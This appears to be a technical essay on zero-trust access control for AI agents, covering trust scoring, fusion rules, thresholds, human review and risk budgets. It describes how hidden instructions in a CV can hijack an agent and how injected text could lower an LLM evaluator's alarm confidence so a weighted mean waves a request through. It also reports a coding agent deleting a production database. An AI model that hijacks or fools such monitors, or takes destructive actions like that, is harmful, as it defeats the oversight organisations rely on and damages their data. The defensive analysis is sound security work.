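These numbers can be calculated from counts. With r observations in favour and s against, Jøsang sets b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2) and u = 2 / (r + s + 2), where the 2 is a standard allowance for starting without evidence. An agent with one good session and one bad one has a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.5. An agent with 49 of each has a belief of 0.49, a disbelief of 0.49 and an uncertainty of only 0.02. At a base rate of 0.5, both agents have a probability of 0.5, but the engine has far more reason to rely on that figure for the second agent.

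The default base rate for a yes-or-no question is 0.5, which can be badly wrong. In Jøsang's example, the default would imply that a patient the doctor has not yet examined has a 50% chance of having a particular infectious disease, when the rate in the population is normally much lower. If we assume that attackers hijack one in 100 of the agent's sessions, the matching base rate is 0.99. But then a session with no evidence also gets a probability of 0.99, which is high enough for almost any threshold. A policy that uses realistic base rates therefore also needs a limit on uncertainty, so that sessions with too little evidence can't open a sensitive resource.

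### Different rules for trust and risk

Bradatsch and colleagues built their second trust algorithm on subjective logic. In their example, Alice enters the correct password after five failed attempts. The correct password gives a belief of 0.2 that she is trustworthy. The failures could come from someone guessing, so disbelief is 0.6. The remaining 0.2 is uncertainty, since she may just have mistyped. With the default base rate, the result is:

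0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3

The algorithm forms an opinion like this for each attribute and then combines the opinions. For trust, it uses weighted belief fusion, which averages the evidence and gives more weight to opinions with less uncertainty. Bradatsch and colleagues chose it because it lets some attributes, such as a retina scan, count for more than others, such as a password. They warn that the extra mathematics increases the risk of errors. Their example contains an error, giving the uncertainty that sets the password's weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.3 in another.

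The threshold in this system is a risk level, the estimated probability that granting the request will cause damage. To calculate it, the algorithm uses cumulative fusion, which adds evidence instead of averaging it. Suppose, using invented counts, that one risk attribute provides eight pieces of evidence that access would cause damage and none against. Its belief is 0.8 and its uncertainty 0.2, so the risk is 0.90. A second attribute provides two more pieces of evidence for damage and none against. Cumulative fusion adds them to make ten, and the risk rises to 0.92. Weighted fusion takes a weighted average of about 5.7, and the risk falls to 0.87, even though the second attribute is further evidence of damage. Bradatsch and colleagues rejected weighted fusion for risk because it can lower the belief in damage in this way.

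They also say that an up-to-date service should not compensate for an outdated operating system, but cumulative fusion can allow this. In their example, an up-to-date system has a disbelief in damage of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If an up-to-date service has the same values, and an outdated system has a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, then there are eight pieces of evidence for damage and eight against. The combined risk is 0.50, down from 0.90 for the outdated system alone. The engine could prevent this by treating an up-to-date service as no evidence about damage, with an uncertainty of 1. The risk would then stay at 0.90.

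Cumulative fusion also depends on the evidence being independent. The fused uncertainty of two opinions is:

u₁ × u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁ × u₂)

Fusing two opinions that each have an uncertainty of 0.2 gives an uncertainty of 0.04 / 0.36, or about 0.11, even if the second opinion is a copy of the first. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to zero as more opinions are fused. Ten copies of one report would therefore produce near certainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) applies subjective logic to structured safety arguments and uses cumulative fusion for independent opinions about alternative pieces of support for a claim.

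The order in which evidence arrives can also change the result. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) shows that some fusion rules need a special formula for more than two sources, because fusing opinions in pairs can make the result depend on the order. Its formula for weighted fusion takes all the opinions at once. Order can affect ordinary scores too. If an engine averages the agent's first two scores, then averages the result with the third, and so on, it ends at 0.57 when the CV's source comes last and 0.84 when it comes first, while the true mean is 0.76. The engine could therefore refuse or allow the same request depending on which check finished first.

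The other problem is an opinion with zero uncertainty. Mathematically, it represents infinite evidence, so cumulative and averaging fusion give no weight to any opinion that has some uncertainty. One faulty check that returns complete certainty could therefore decide the outcome alone. An engine can prevent this by requiring every opinion to have at least a little uncertainty.

### Separate scores for user, device and channel

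Bradatsch and colleagues calculate separate trust scores for the user, the device and the communication channel. The engine allows a request only if all three exceed the risk level. They keep the scores apart because a high device score should not offset an untrustworthy user. If Alice scores 0.3 while her laptop and her connection both score 0.95, the mean is 0.73, which would pass a threshold of 0.70. With separate scores, she fails at any risk level of 0.3 or above.

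This amounts to averaging within each category and taking the minimum across categories. Within a category, one signal can still compensate for another, so a familiar login time might make up for an unusual rate of requests. Bradatsch and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores also make it harder to choose suitable risk levels. In their example, the up-to-date server has a risk level of 0.1, so Alice's score of 0.3 is enough for the user part of the decision, even though it implies she is probably not trustworthy.

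None of the 29 attributes in the Ulm list describes the text that a requester has just read, so a poisoned CV read by an AI agent might not lower any of the three category scores. An engine could score the agent's input as a separate category. The agent's high identity score then could not raise the CV's score of 0.20.

### Vetoes and a weighted mean in Agentic-ZTA

*Agentic-ZTA* combines vetoes with a weighted mean. Its eight "evaluators" are AI agents that assess requests, as distinct from the agents that make them. Three core evaluators check identity, certificates and known threats. Five supporting evaluators cover data access policy, security events, device state, compliance and activity logs. Each evaluator recommends allowing or denying the request, and returns a trust score and a confidence value, both between 0 and 1.

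The procedure works as follows:

1. The policy engine calls the core evaluators that are relevant to the request. If none responds, it denies the request.
2. If any core evaluator recommends denial, the engine denies the request without calling the supporting evaluators or calculating a score.
3. Otherwise, the engine calls the relevant supporting evaluators and combines all the scores, core and supporting, in a mean weighted by confidence.
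4. It allows the request if the mean is at least as high as the threshold for the part of the network that holds the resource.

With c for confidence and s for score, the mean is:

T = (c₁ × s₁ + c₂ × s₂ + …) / (c₁ + c₂ + …)

The paper gives example thresholds of 0.70 for a less sensitive zone and 0.85 for a more sensitive one. In its main example, a military drone requests to write to a shared data store. Four evaluators each give a score of 1.0, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95, so T is 1.0. The confidences don't affect T here, because a weighted mean of equal scores is the same whatever the weights.

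In a second example, a drone presents a certificate that is already in use in another session, which suggests that someone has copied it. The certificate evaluator finds a valid signature and gives 1.0 with a confidence of 0.85. The identity evaluator detects the duplicate session and recommends denial, with a score of 0.0 and a confidence of 0.60. This recommendation acts as a veto, so the engine denies the request at once. Without the veto, if two supporting evaluators had each given 1.0 with a confidence of 0.95, T would have been 2.75 / 3.35 = 0.82, which is high enough for a zone with a threshold of 0.70.

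Supporting evaluators have no veto, and this is a serious weakness. Suppose three evaluators give 1.0 with confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70, and a supporting evaluator raises an alarm, with a score of 0.0 and a confidence of 0.30:

T = (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.70 + 0) / (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.70 + 0.30) = 2.60 / 2.90 = 0.90

The engine allows the request even at the stricter threshold of 0.85. With an equal-weight mean, the score would be 0.75 and the engine would refuse the request, so weighting by confidence makes the decision less safe in this case.

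With a threshold of 0.85, the alarm would need a confidence of about 0.46 to stop the request. With a threshold of 0.70, it couldn't stop the request, since even a confidence of 1.0 gives a T of 0.72. Adding evaluators makes the problem worse. If all eight respond and seven give 1.0 with a confidence of 0.95, an alarm from the eighth with a confidence of 1.0 leaves T at 0.87, still above 0.85. A hijacked agent normally keeps its valid identity and certificate, so two of the three core evaluators may detect nothing wrong. If the threat evaluator also misses the attack, the remaining evidence may be in the activity logs, whose evaluator can't veto.

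Subjective logic wouldn't fix this without a change in structure. Suppose the engine turned each confidence into belief or disbelief, left the rest as uncertainty, and applied weighted fusion with a base rate of 0.5. The three approvals and one weak alarm would then give 0.96, which is even higher. The alarm counts for little because its uncertainty is high, and averaging lets the approvals outweigh it.

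The weighted mean also does not reflect how confident the evaluators are overall. If every confidence in the calculation were a tenth as large, T would still be 0.90, because the factor cancels out. If only one core evaluator responds, with a score of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.05, T is 1.0. Subjective logic handles this case better. A belief of 0.05, an uncertainty of 0.95 and a base rate of 0.5 would give a probability of 0.525, well below either threshold.

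A compromised evaluator can tip a close decision towards access, although the paper says that it can at worst block access and can never allow it unilaterally. The paper's claim is true only in the narrow sense that one approval can't override another core evaluator's veto. If three honest evaluators each give 0.80 with a confidence of 0.70, T is 0.80 and the engine refuses the request in the stricter zone. If a compromised fourth evaluator gives 1.0 with a confidence of 1.0, T rises to 0.86 and the engine allows the request. A compromised core evaluator can also withhold its veto, which would matter in the example of the copied certificate, where only the identity evaluator recommended denial.

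### Confidence reported by a language model

The confidences in *Agentic-ZTA* come from language models assessing their own answers. Of the sample evaluator prompts in the paper, only the identity evaluator's prompt calls for a confidence. The prompt specifies a number between 0 and 1 but doesn't define what a value such as 0.70 should mean. The formula that combines the scores is fixed and easy to audit, but it uses weights that a model generates. The paper reports how often the final decisions are correct but reports no test of whether evaluators are right more often when they give higher confidences.

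An organisation could run such a test on past requests with known outcomes, just as it would check the calibration of a trust score. If assessments with a confidence of 0.95 are correct 80% of the time, the engine can replace 0.95 with 0.80. It could instead ignore the stated confidence and weight each evaluator by its measured record. Subjective logic has an operation for this called trust discounting. *Subjective Logic Encodings* describes it as increasing the uncertainty of an opinion based on a separate opinion about the source's reliability.

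All the evaluators also run on the same model, Llama 3.1, with different prompts, tools and collections of policies, so they resemble the jury more than a set of independent witnesses. The different tools and policies give them partly different evidence, but a weakness in the model could lead several of them to make the same mistake. Agreement among eight evaluators might then provide little more assurance than the judgment of one. The paper lists the shared model as a limitation and suggests testing separate models for each evaluator.

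An attacker may also be able to get a request through by adding reassuring text that makes an evaluator slightly less confident in its alarm. Each evaluator's prompt includes details of the request and the retrieved policy text, and the paper did not test resistance to prompt injection. In the earlier calculation, an alarm with a confidence of 0.50 would have reduced T to 0.84 and stopped the request. At 0.40, T is 0.87 and the request goes through, even though the evaluator still raises the alarm.

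### Vetoes plus a score, or a score alone

In a weighted mean, a signal can act as a veto if its weight is large enough. If a signal with weight w fails with a score of 0 and every other signal has a perfect score of 1, the total is 1 − w, so the signal can stop the request by itself only if its weight is more than 1 minus the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, it needs a weight of more than 0.15, and at most six signals can have that much because the weights add up to 1. At 0.70, it needs more than 0.30, and at most three can have that much. A pure score therefore can't let a large number of checks each stop a request, and the lower the threshold, the fewer can.

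In Bayesian terms, a veto sets the odds that a request is legitimate to zero, so no other evidence can raise them. This is strictly justified only for a signal that never appears in a legitimate request. A revoked certificate or an action outside the agent's permissions comes close to that by definition. An unusual hour or a scanner warning also occurs in legitimate work, so these signals belong in a score, where other evidence can outweigh them.

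Vetoes can also block legitimate requests. If three core evaluators each wrongly deny 2% of legitimate requests and their errors are independent, together they block about 6%. An attacker who learns how to trigger a veto can also lock out a legitimate agent. In *Agentic-ZTA*, a language model decides whether to use the veto, so one model's judgement is enough to deny access, even though the fixed formula prevents a model's judgement alone from granting it. A veto based on a fact that ordinary software can check, such as whether a certificate is on the revoked list, doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

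Combining vetoes with a score is still safer than using a score alone when one failure is enough to cause serious harm. The engine first checks the conditions that nothing should outweigh, then uses the score to weigh evidence that is informative but not decisive. If a supporting evaluator raises a strong alarm, the engine could hold the request, whatever the mean score, until a person or a more reliable check has reviewed it. This would keep the alarm from being averaged away without giving the evaluator a full veto.

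The source of the text is a difficult case. An agent whose job is to read strangers' CVs would be useless if reading one triggered an automatic veto. The veto could instead depend on both the source of the text and the requested action. After reading a CV, the agent could still add notes to that applicant's file, but it could not open the staff list or send data outside the company. The request for the staff list would then fail even with perfect scores for identity, attestation and past behaviour.

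## Where should the threshold lie, and what should happen near it?

The thresholds so far have been invented numbers or example values, such as the 0.70 and 0.85 in *Agentic-ZTA*. Bradatsch and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that many papers left the threshold undefined, while others used a fairly static value without clearly explaining it. A few papers tied it to the sensitivity of the resource or the risk of the access. An organisation that can estimate even roughly what its mistakes cost can calculate a threshold instead.

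### A threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a request is legitimate, B the benefit of granting a legitimate request, and L the loss from granting a bad one. Refusing counts as zero. On average, granting the request is worth

p × B − (1 − p) × L

The policy engine should grant the request when this is at least zero, which happens when

p ≥ L / (L + B)

Suppose the organisation gains 10 when it opens the staff list for a legitimate request and loses 990 when the list leaks. The threshold is then 990 / (990 + 10) = 0.99. If the organisation grants 1,000 requests that each have a 0.99 probability of being legitimate, on average it gains 9,900 from the 990 legitimate ones and loses 9,900 from the 10 bad ones, so it breaks even.

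Only the ratio of L to B matters, so the unit can be dollars, hours or anything else. Here are some invented values of L and B for the agent that sorts job applications.

| Action | B | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the staff calendar | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Add a note to an applicant's file | 5 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Open the staff list | 10 | 990 | 0.99 |
| Change a salary | 10 | 9,990 | 0.999 |

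An agent with a probability of 0.95 can do the first two but not the last two. The threshold of 0.99 allows one bad request in 100, ten times as many as the threshold of 0.999, even though the two numbers are close.

The formula needs a calibrated probability. In the earlier calibration example, an engine that compared the raw scores with 0.99 would refuse all 10,000 requests, including the 9,000 that scored 0.9, of which 99.9% were legitimate. The formula is also based on averages, so an organisation that could not survive a particular loss should enter a larger L than the financial cost.

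### Adding a human reviewer

Suppose the engine can also send a request to a person, at a cost of 2 per review. Assume for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Every legitimate request then earns 10 and every bad one is rejected, so review is worth 10p − 2.

Review is better than refusal when 10p is more than 2, which means p is above 0.20. Allowing the request without review saves the review cost of 2 but adds an expected loss of 990 × (1 − p), so it is better than review only when 1 − p is below 2 / 990, which means p is above about 0.998. The engine should therefore refuse below 0.20, ask for review between 0.20 and 0.998, and allow above that. For a review cost of c, the two limits are c / B and 1 − c / L.

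The old threshold of 0.99 no longer applies, because it lies inside the review band. The session with the flagged CV had a 0.66 probability of being sound, so it would go to a reviewer. If review costs more than 9.9, it isn't useful at any probability.

Real reviewers get tired. In a column for SC Media, Etay Maor of Cato Networks describes "approval fatigue", in which people who sign off on many prompts start clicking "approve" without looking properly. The column is opinion and gives no measurements, but it is easy to calculate how much the problem would matter. Let m be the share of bad requests that the reviewer wrongly approves, and assume that the reviewer still approves all the legitimate ones. Review is now worth

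p × B − (1 − p) × m × L − c

and the limits become:

refuse below (c + m × L) / (B + m × L)

allow above 1 − c / ((1 − m) × L)

| Bad requests the reviewer catches | Refuse below | Allow above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.998 |
| 99% | 0.598 | 0.998 |
| 95% | 0.866 | 0.998 |
| 80% | 0.962 | 0.997 |
| 50% | 0.984 | 0.996 |

Missed bad requests hardly change the upper limit but raise the lower one sharply. If a reviewer misses only 1 bad request in 100, the lower limit rises from 0.20 to about 0.60. At a probability of 0.5, for example, legitimate requests earn an average of 5 per request reviewed, missed attacks cost 4.95, and the review costs 2, so review loses money. If the reviewer catches less than about 20% of bad requests, the band disappears and the engine should go back to the single threshold of 0.99.

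So an organisation shouldn't send every suspicious request to a human for approval. A tired reviewer is still useful for requests that are probably fine, but the engine should refuse the very doubtful ones. The catch rate also depends on how many requests the reviewer receives, since a wider band means more prompts and probably less attention to each. An organisation can measure the rate by mixing in harmless test requests whose right answer it already knows.

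### What the Ulm rule leaves out

Bradatsch and colleagues propose a threshold that changes with the risk of each request. Their engine calculates a risk level from nine attributes, including the requested action, the sensitivity of the data, the server's software updates and whether the network is under attack. In the version based on subjective logic, the scores for user, device and channel must each exceed this level.

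Bradatsch and colleagues define risk as a combination of how much damage could occur and how likely it is, but their formula for the risk level produces only the likelihood. Alice's trust score of 0.3 was enough for the user part of the decision because the code repository's risk level was 0.1.

With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 990, a cost-based threshold would refuse her. Granting the request would be worth

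0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 990 = −690

A score of 0.3 is high enough only if the loss from a bad request is less than about 43% of the benefit from a good one. It's hard to imagine a company valuing its source code that way.

An untrustworthy user might do no harm, so, more charitably, we can treat 0.1 as the real probability of damage. If q is that probability and D is the size of the damage, the engine should grant the request when p × B is at least q × D. In Alice's case, 0.3 × 10 must be at least 0.1 × D, so the damage can be no more than 30. The Ulm comparison of p with q works only when damage and benefit are the same size. If the damage were 990 and the benefit still 10, p would have to be at least 99 times q.

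The default base rate of 0.5 makes the rule even more lenient. A user about whom the engine has no evidence gets a trust score of 0.5, which is also higher than 0.1. If the engine has no evidence about the device or channel either, they pass too, and the user gets access to the repository.

An expert could compensate by entering an exaggerated probability of damage for sensitive data, but then the number would no longer be a probability. It would be clearer to keep L and p separate. An outdated server raises L because a bad request does more harm on average, while an attack on the network lowers p because bad requests become more common. If the engine lowers p for the attack and also raises the threshold, it counts the same evidence twice. The Ulm design is still right to recalculate for every request, because these conditions change during the day.

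### When almost every request is legitimate

The rarity of attacks causes a further difficulty, known as the base-rate problem. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are malicious, and that a detector flags 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are genuine, even though the detector sounds very accurate. A flagged request still has a 0.9906 probability of being legitimate, just above the threshold of 0.99. If the engine can only allow or refuse, it should let the flagged requests through. Refusing them would prevent losses of 95 × 990 = 94,050 but give up benefits of 9,999 × 10 = 99,990, leaving the organisation slightly worse off than if it had no detector.

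Reviewing the alarms changes this result. Checking all 10,094 costs 20,188, and a perfect reviewer would prevent the full 94,050 in losses. Review is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than about 21% of the attacks. But only one alarm in 106 is real, and checking them all takes 168 hours at a minute each, so reviewers might start approving by habit.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more attacks. A detector that flagged all 100 malicious requests would still be wrong in 99% of its alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and nearly 9% of all alarms would be genuine. The probability that a flagged request is legitimate would drop to 0.91, which is low enough that refusing it would be the right decision even without a reviewer.

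An engine that assumes the wrong base rate can be far off in its estimates. If it started from the default of 0.5, which treats half of all requests as malicious, it would calculate a 99% chance that a flagged request was an attack, when the true figure is 0.9%.

Different kinds of work also need different base rates. An agent that reads text from strangers all day probably meets more attacks than one that copies a database at night. If 1 in 100 of the first agent's requests is malicious, a request that triggers the same alarm has only a 51% chance of being legitimate. The engine should therefore respond to the alarm differently for each agent, even if the threshold and the harm from wrong decisions are the same for both.

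### Responses between allowing and refusing

Human review is one of several responses between outright approval and outright refusal. The engine can calculate the expected value of each response at the current probability and choose the one with the highest.

Suppose an agent with a probability of 0.95 asks for permission to change personnel records. Full access has a benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 990, so it is worth 9.5 − 49.5 = −40. Read-only access has a smaller benefit of 6 and a smaller possible loss of 54, so it is worth 5.7 − 2.7 = 3. The engine should therefore grant read-only access. Adding this option also raises the threshold for full access from 0.99, when the only alternative was refusal, to about 0.996.

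A delay works more like a review. If holding a payment for an hour costs 1 and 60% of fraudulent payments are discovered within that hour, delaying is the best choice under the earlier formula for probabilities between about 0.978 and 0.998. The delay helps only if someone checks the payment during that hour or new evidence arrives.

The responses differ in how well they work against an agent that has followed an instruction hidden in a document.

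| Response | What it does | Against a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Prevents changes | The agent can still copy out what it reads |
| Extra authentication | Tests for another credential | Little use, since the agent's credentials are genuine |
| Delay | Gives time for more evidence or a cancellation | Useful if someone or something checks in the meantime |
| Sandbox | Confines the action to an isolated environment | Useful for running code or editing files, but not for messages that must leave |
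| Approval | Has a person check the action | Useful if the person sees the exact action and pays attention |

Maor recommends an extra layer of security for every high-risk action, such as deleting data or transferring money, even if the agent has logged in fully and seems to be behaving normally. This is sensible, provided the extra layer does more than make the agent log in again.

### Risk-based login

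Systems have long asked human users for extra authentication. In risk-based login, a system estimates how likely it is that someone other than the account's owner is signing in, and asks for more proof when the risk is high. Microsoft sells this as part of Entra, its identity service. According to Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies*, an administrator can set conditions on two kinds of risk. Sign-in risk is the probability that a particular login does not come from the account's owner. User risk applies to the whole account, and rises if, for example, the owner's credentials have leaked.

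Entra reports risk as a level, such as medium or high, and the administrator chooses a response to each level. For a risky sign-in, a typical response is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone. Entradiff's *Identity Protection Policies* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists three options for a risky account as of June 2026: start a repair process suited to the user's login method, require a new password, or block access. The sign-in policy also prevents anyone from registering a second factor during a risky session. Otherwise, a thief could register their own phone and pass every later check.

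The same level of risk can justify different responses. Augmentt's *Template family* describes two levels of the CIS benchmark, a security checklist for Microsoft 365. When sign-in risk is medium or high, level 1 requires multifactor authentication, while level 2 blocks the sign-in.

The cost formula can produce either recommendation. Suppose the extra check costs a legitimate user 0.05 and stops 90% of thieves. With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 990, the check is the best response when the probability that a login is legitimate is between about 0.91 and 0.9999, so a login at 0.95 should get the check. If the loss is 9,900, the lower limit rises to about 0.99 and the same login should be blocked. To do this calculation for Entra, an administrator would need to know roughly what probability "medium" stands for.

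The check suits people because it is easy for an honest user to pass and hard for a thief. If a hijacked agent can pass the check automatically, m is 1, so the check stops no attacks and its value is always lower than that of allowing the request.

### BeyondCorp's trust tiers

Google's BeyondCorp system adjusts a device's access as the device's condition changes. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a component, the Trust Inferer, that assigns each device to a trust tier based on dozens of facts about it. Each resource requires a minimum tier. A laptop that lacks some noncritical updates drops to an intermediate tier and loses access to some business applications. A laptop that lacks a critical update, or whose antivirus software reports an infection, may only be able to contact the services that repair it. A device reported stolen can lose all access.

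BeyondCorp defines its access tiers by lists of yes-or-no conditions instead of a weighted score, so nobody has to choose weights. To qualify for a high tier, a device might have to be encrypted, run all its management software, have the latest security updates and show consistent data across every source. Each access request is still either granted or denied.

A higher tier also brings stricter checks. Osborn and colleagues explain that Google checks more often that the user is present on devices that can reach more sensitive data, and gives those devices credentials that expire sooner. This keeps L down, because a stolen session on a high-tier device doesn't last long. The stricter checks also give employees a reason not to ask for a higher tier than they need.

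Google started with four tiers, but employees couldn't work out which one they needed to reach all their systems. Google (2019) concluded that the extra middle tier caused "intense confusion without much benefit". It now puts the vast majority of devices in one of three tiers: Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access. A system that seems to fall between two tiers has to use the stricter one. The cost formula would give every resource its own threshold, because it leaves out that people have to understand a policy to work with it and that their confusion costs money.

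Errors spread quickly in an automatic system. Osborn and colleagues report that a change in a device's state usually takes effect in less than a second, so a bug in a rule could remove access from thousands of good machines almost at once. Google monitors a new rule before enforcing it, using dashboards that track its effect on employees over 30-day periods. It also recommends an alarm that goes off when the system lowers or raises the trust of too many machines together. An organisation that uses scores could test a new threshold in the same way, by logging the requests it would have refused.

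### The JASON report and transactional risk

The idea of basing access on estimated risk is older than zero trust. In *Horizontal Integration* (2004), JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, examined the military's system for classified information. The group found the system so unwieldy that frustrated personnel often bypassed it (The Washington Times, 2004). People deliberately gave documents too low a classification so that they could carry them between meetings. Images from the Predator drone were unclassified, and troops protected them with improvised practices.

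A simple calculation can easily miss this drawback of strict thresholds. The formula assigns refusal a value of zero, but a refused employee who emails the file to a private account instead creates a new risk. If refusing a legitimate request leads to a workaround with an average loss of 30, granting it is worth 40 more than refusing it, and the threshold for a loss of 990 falls from 0.99 to about 0.96.

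JASON called for a system based on transactional risk, meaning the chance that a particular transaction will be compromised. This would replace classification levels, which reflect how damaging a document would be if it leaked. In its example, showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen, which the report calls soft access, is less risky than giving the same person a paper copy, or hard access. Soft access is a graded response, like read-only permission.

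The report also suggested a currency of risk, in which one token would stand for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document for one day, on screen only. People could trade tokens for different kinds of access. JASON didn't provide a mathematical method for valuing them, and researchers at IBM and the US Department of Defense took up that problem a few years later.

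### Fuzzy Multi-Level Security

*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) starts from a classic military rule under which a person can read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as the document's sensitivity and covers its subject categories. The rule in effect assumes that the probability of a leak is zero when the clearance is high enough and one when it isn't, and the paper replaces this jump with a curve.

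They first calculate a "temptation index", which rises as a document becomes more sensitive and falls as the reader's clearance gets higher:

temptation = a^(document level − clearance level) / (m − document level)

In their worked tables, a is 10 and m is 11. (This m is a ceiling on sensitivity, above which no machine should make the decision, and has nothing to do with missed attacks.) A second formula turns the index into a probability between 0 and 1:

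probability of a leak = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − temptation))

The risk is the leak probability multiplied by the document's value. A person with level 5 clearance who wants a level 6 document has a temptation index of 10 / 5 = 2 and a leak probability of 0.27. The next table uses the published probabilities, sets each document's value to 10 to the power of its level, and leaves out the subject categories.

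| Document level | Old rule | Probability of a leak | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Allow | 0.048 | 10,000 | 481 |
| 5 | Allow | 0.056 | 100,000 | 5,555 |
| 6 | Refuse | 0.269 | 1,000,000 | 268,900 |
| 7 | Refuse | 1.000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The organisation then divides the scale of risk into bands. The system allows access below a "soft boundary" and refuses it above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows access but adds safeguards, such as recording the session in detail, requiring a later review, running the program in a sandbox, or limiting how fast information can flow out. The level 6 document, for instance, would fall in this middle band if the soft boundary were 10,000 and the hard one 1,000,000. The organisation can move the boundaries in an emergency, when sharing information quickly is worth more.

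Cheng and colleagues call their probabilities guesses, and argue that every access policy is a guess about future behaviour. They require only that the probability rise with the index. That puts accesses in a sensible order, but the boundaries are in units of expected damage, so they are only as reliable as the guesses. In the published tables, for example, even someone with the highest clearance has a 4.7% chance of leaking the least sensitive document, which would mean one leak in every 21 readings.

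Some safeguards also come too late. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that a malicious user may do damage before the mitigating steps take effect. A detailed log of a leak, for example, helps investigators but doesn't recover the document. For serious and irreversible losses, a sandbox or a limit on outgoing data protects better than an audit because it works during the access.

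IBM built a prototype of the Fuzzy Multi-Level Security model into System S, which analyses large streams of data. The model governed only what human users could see. Programs inside the system stayed under fixed rules and could not read anything above their own label. People are treated more flexibly partly because an organisation can reward or punish them. An AI agent has no salary or career at stake, so detailed auditing is unlikely to deter it as it might deter an employee, although auditing may still help someone notice the problem and switch the agent off.

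### Staying just below the limit

A requester who knows a threshold can stay on the permitted side of it. Suppose payments above 1,000 need approval. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to make an agent send ten payments of 999, and the engine would allow each one, for a total of 9,990. If the limit were lowered to 500, the attacker could still move the same total by using more payments.

A cumulative budget adds the requests together. With a budget of 3,000 a week, three payments of 999 go through and the engine stops the fourth. This works even if no single payment looks suspicious.

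A budget can also count risk instead of money. If each request has a 0.995 probability of being legitimate and a possible loss of 990, its expected loss is 4.95. With a threshold of 0.99, 200 such requests in a row would all pass. But if they all come from the same agent session, a single hijacking could make all of them illegitimate and cost 198,000. A risk budget that limits the session's total expected loss to 100 would stop it after 20 requests, so the most it could lose is 19,800.

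Cheng and colleagues proposed risk budgets for employees, modelled on credit cards. The organisation decides how much total risk it can accept and divides this among its staff. Someone who needs an exceptional document spends part of their allowance on it. Managers later compare the risk each person took with the results they achieved, and adjust the allowance. With the cost-based threshold, the engine needs an estimate of a request's benefit. With a budget, the employee judges the benefit instead, and often knows much more about it. A hijacked agent, however, would spend its whole allowance on the attacker's request, so for agents the budget is useful mainly as a cap on risk.

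The credit-card version charges the user only for risk above the soft boundary. If that boundary is 10,000, someone could make any number of accesses with a risk of 9,999 each without being charged. The System S prototype closes this gap by deducting the full estimated risk of each query.

Many harmless items can also add up to a sensitive collection. One staff member's phone extension is trivial, but the complete directory helps an attacker impersonate colleagues. Cheng and colleagues were exploring a way to account for this by giving each item a small probability of belonging to a higher level. If a directory of 1,000 entries is worth 100,000 to an attacker, the engine can treat each entry as having a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth that much and charge 100 for it. The total charge is then 500 for reading five entries and 100,000 for reading them all.

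An attacker can get around a budget by dividing the work among several accounts, and agents are easy to copy, so one budget should cover all the accounts and agents working for the same person or task. An attacker can also wait for the budget to refill. A thief who takes 25 personnel records a day stays within any daily budget that lets an employee open that many for work. A second budget over three months that counts each record only once would help if the employee mostly reopens the same few hundred files. If the job involves 2,500 different people, a budget can't distinguish the thief from the employee.

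The engine also has to decide when to lift a restriction. Suppose it restricts any account that opens more than 100 records in a day, and lifts the restriction as soon as the daily count falls to 100 or below. A thief can take 300 records on Monday and 99 on Tuesday, and the account is then unrestricted again. With separate thresholds for imposing and lifting the restriction, it might begin above 100 records a day but end only after a week with fewer than 50 a day.

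Setting a higher threshold for gaining access than for losing it prevents access from switching on and off when a score hovers near a single threshold. For example, an agent's score might move through 0.78, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81, 0.86, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74. With a single threshold of 0.80, its access changes four times. If the agent needs 0.85 to gain access and loses it only below 0.75, its access changes twice, at 0.86 and 0.74.

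The gap also lets the agent keep its access at a score of 0.76, which would be too low for a new request. If the consequences of wrong decisions put the threshold at 0.80, it is safer to use 0.80 as the exit and a higher value, such as 0.85, as the entrance. Access will then switch more often than with an exit at 0.75, but the agent will never keep access with a score below the threshold.

Google's grace periods have a similar purpose. A device that breaks a rule keeps its access for a set period, and the user gets a warning with instructions for fixing the problem. This is reasonable for a late browser update but not for an agent that may have been hijacked, because an agent can copy an entire database in a few minutes.

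## What evidence about an AI agent should count, and for how much?

In August 2025, thieves used an AI chat agent's credentials to copy company data from Salesforce, a customer database service. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database. The credentials were valid both times, so a policy engine that relied on them would have approved the requests.

### Two failures that an identity check misses

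The chat agent was Drift, which Salesloft sells to sales teams. Drift connected to customers' Salesforce databases with OAuth tokens, credentials that let one application use another without a password. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott.

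Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 to 18 August the attackers counted the records in each database, exported large volumes of them, and searched the results for passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", so the 700 are better read as organisations at risk than as confirmed thefts. The attacks stopped on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens.

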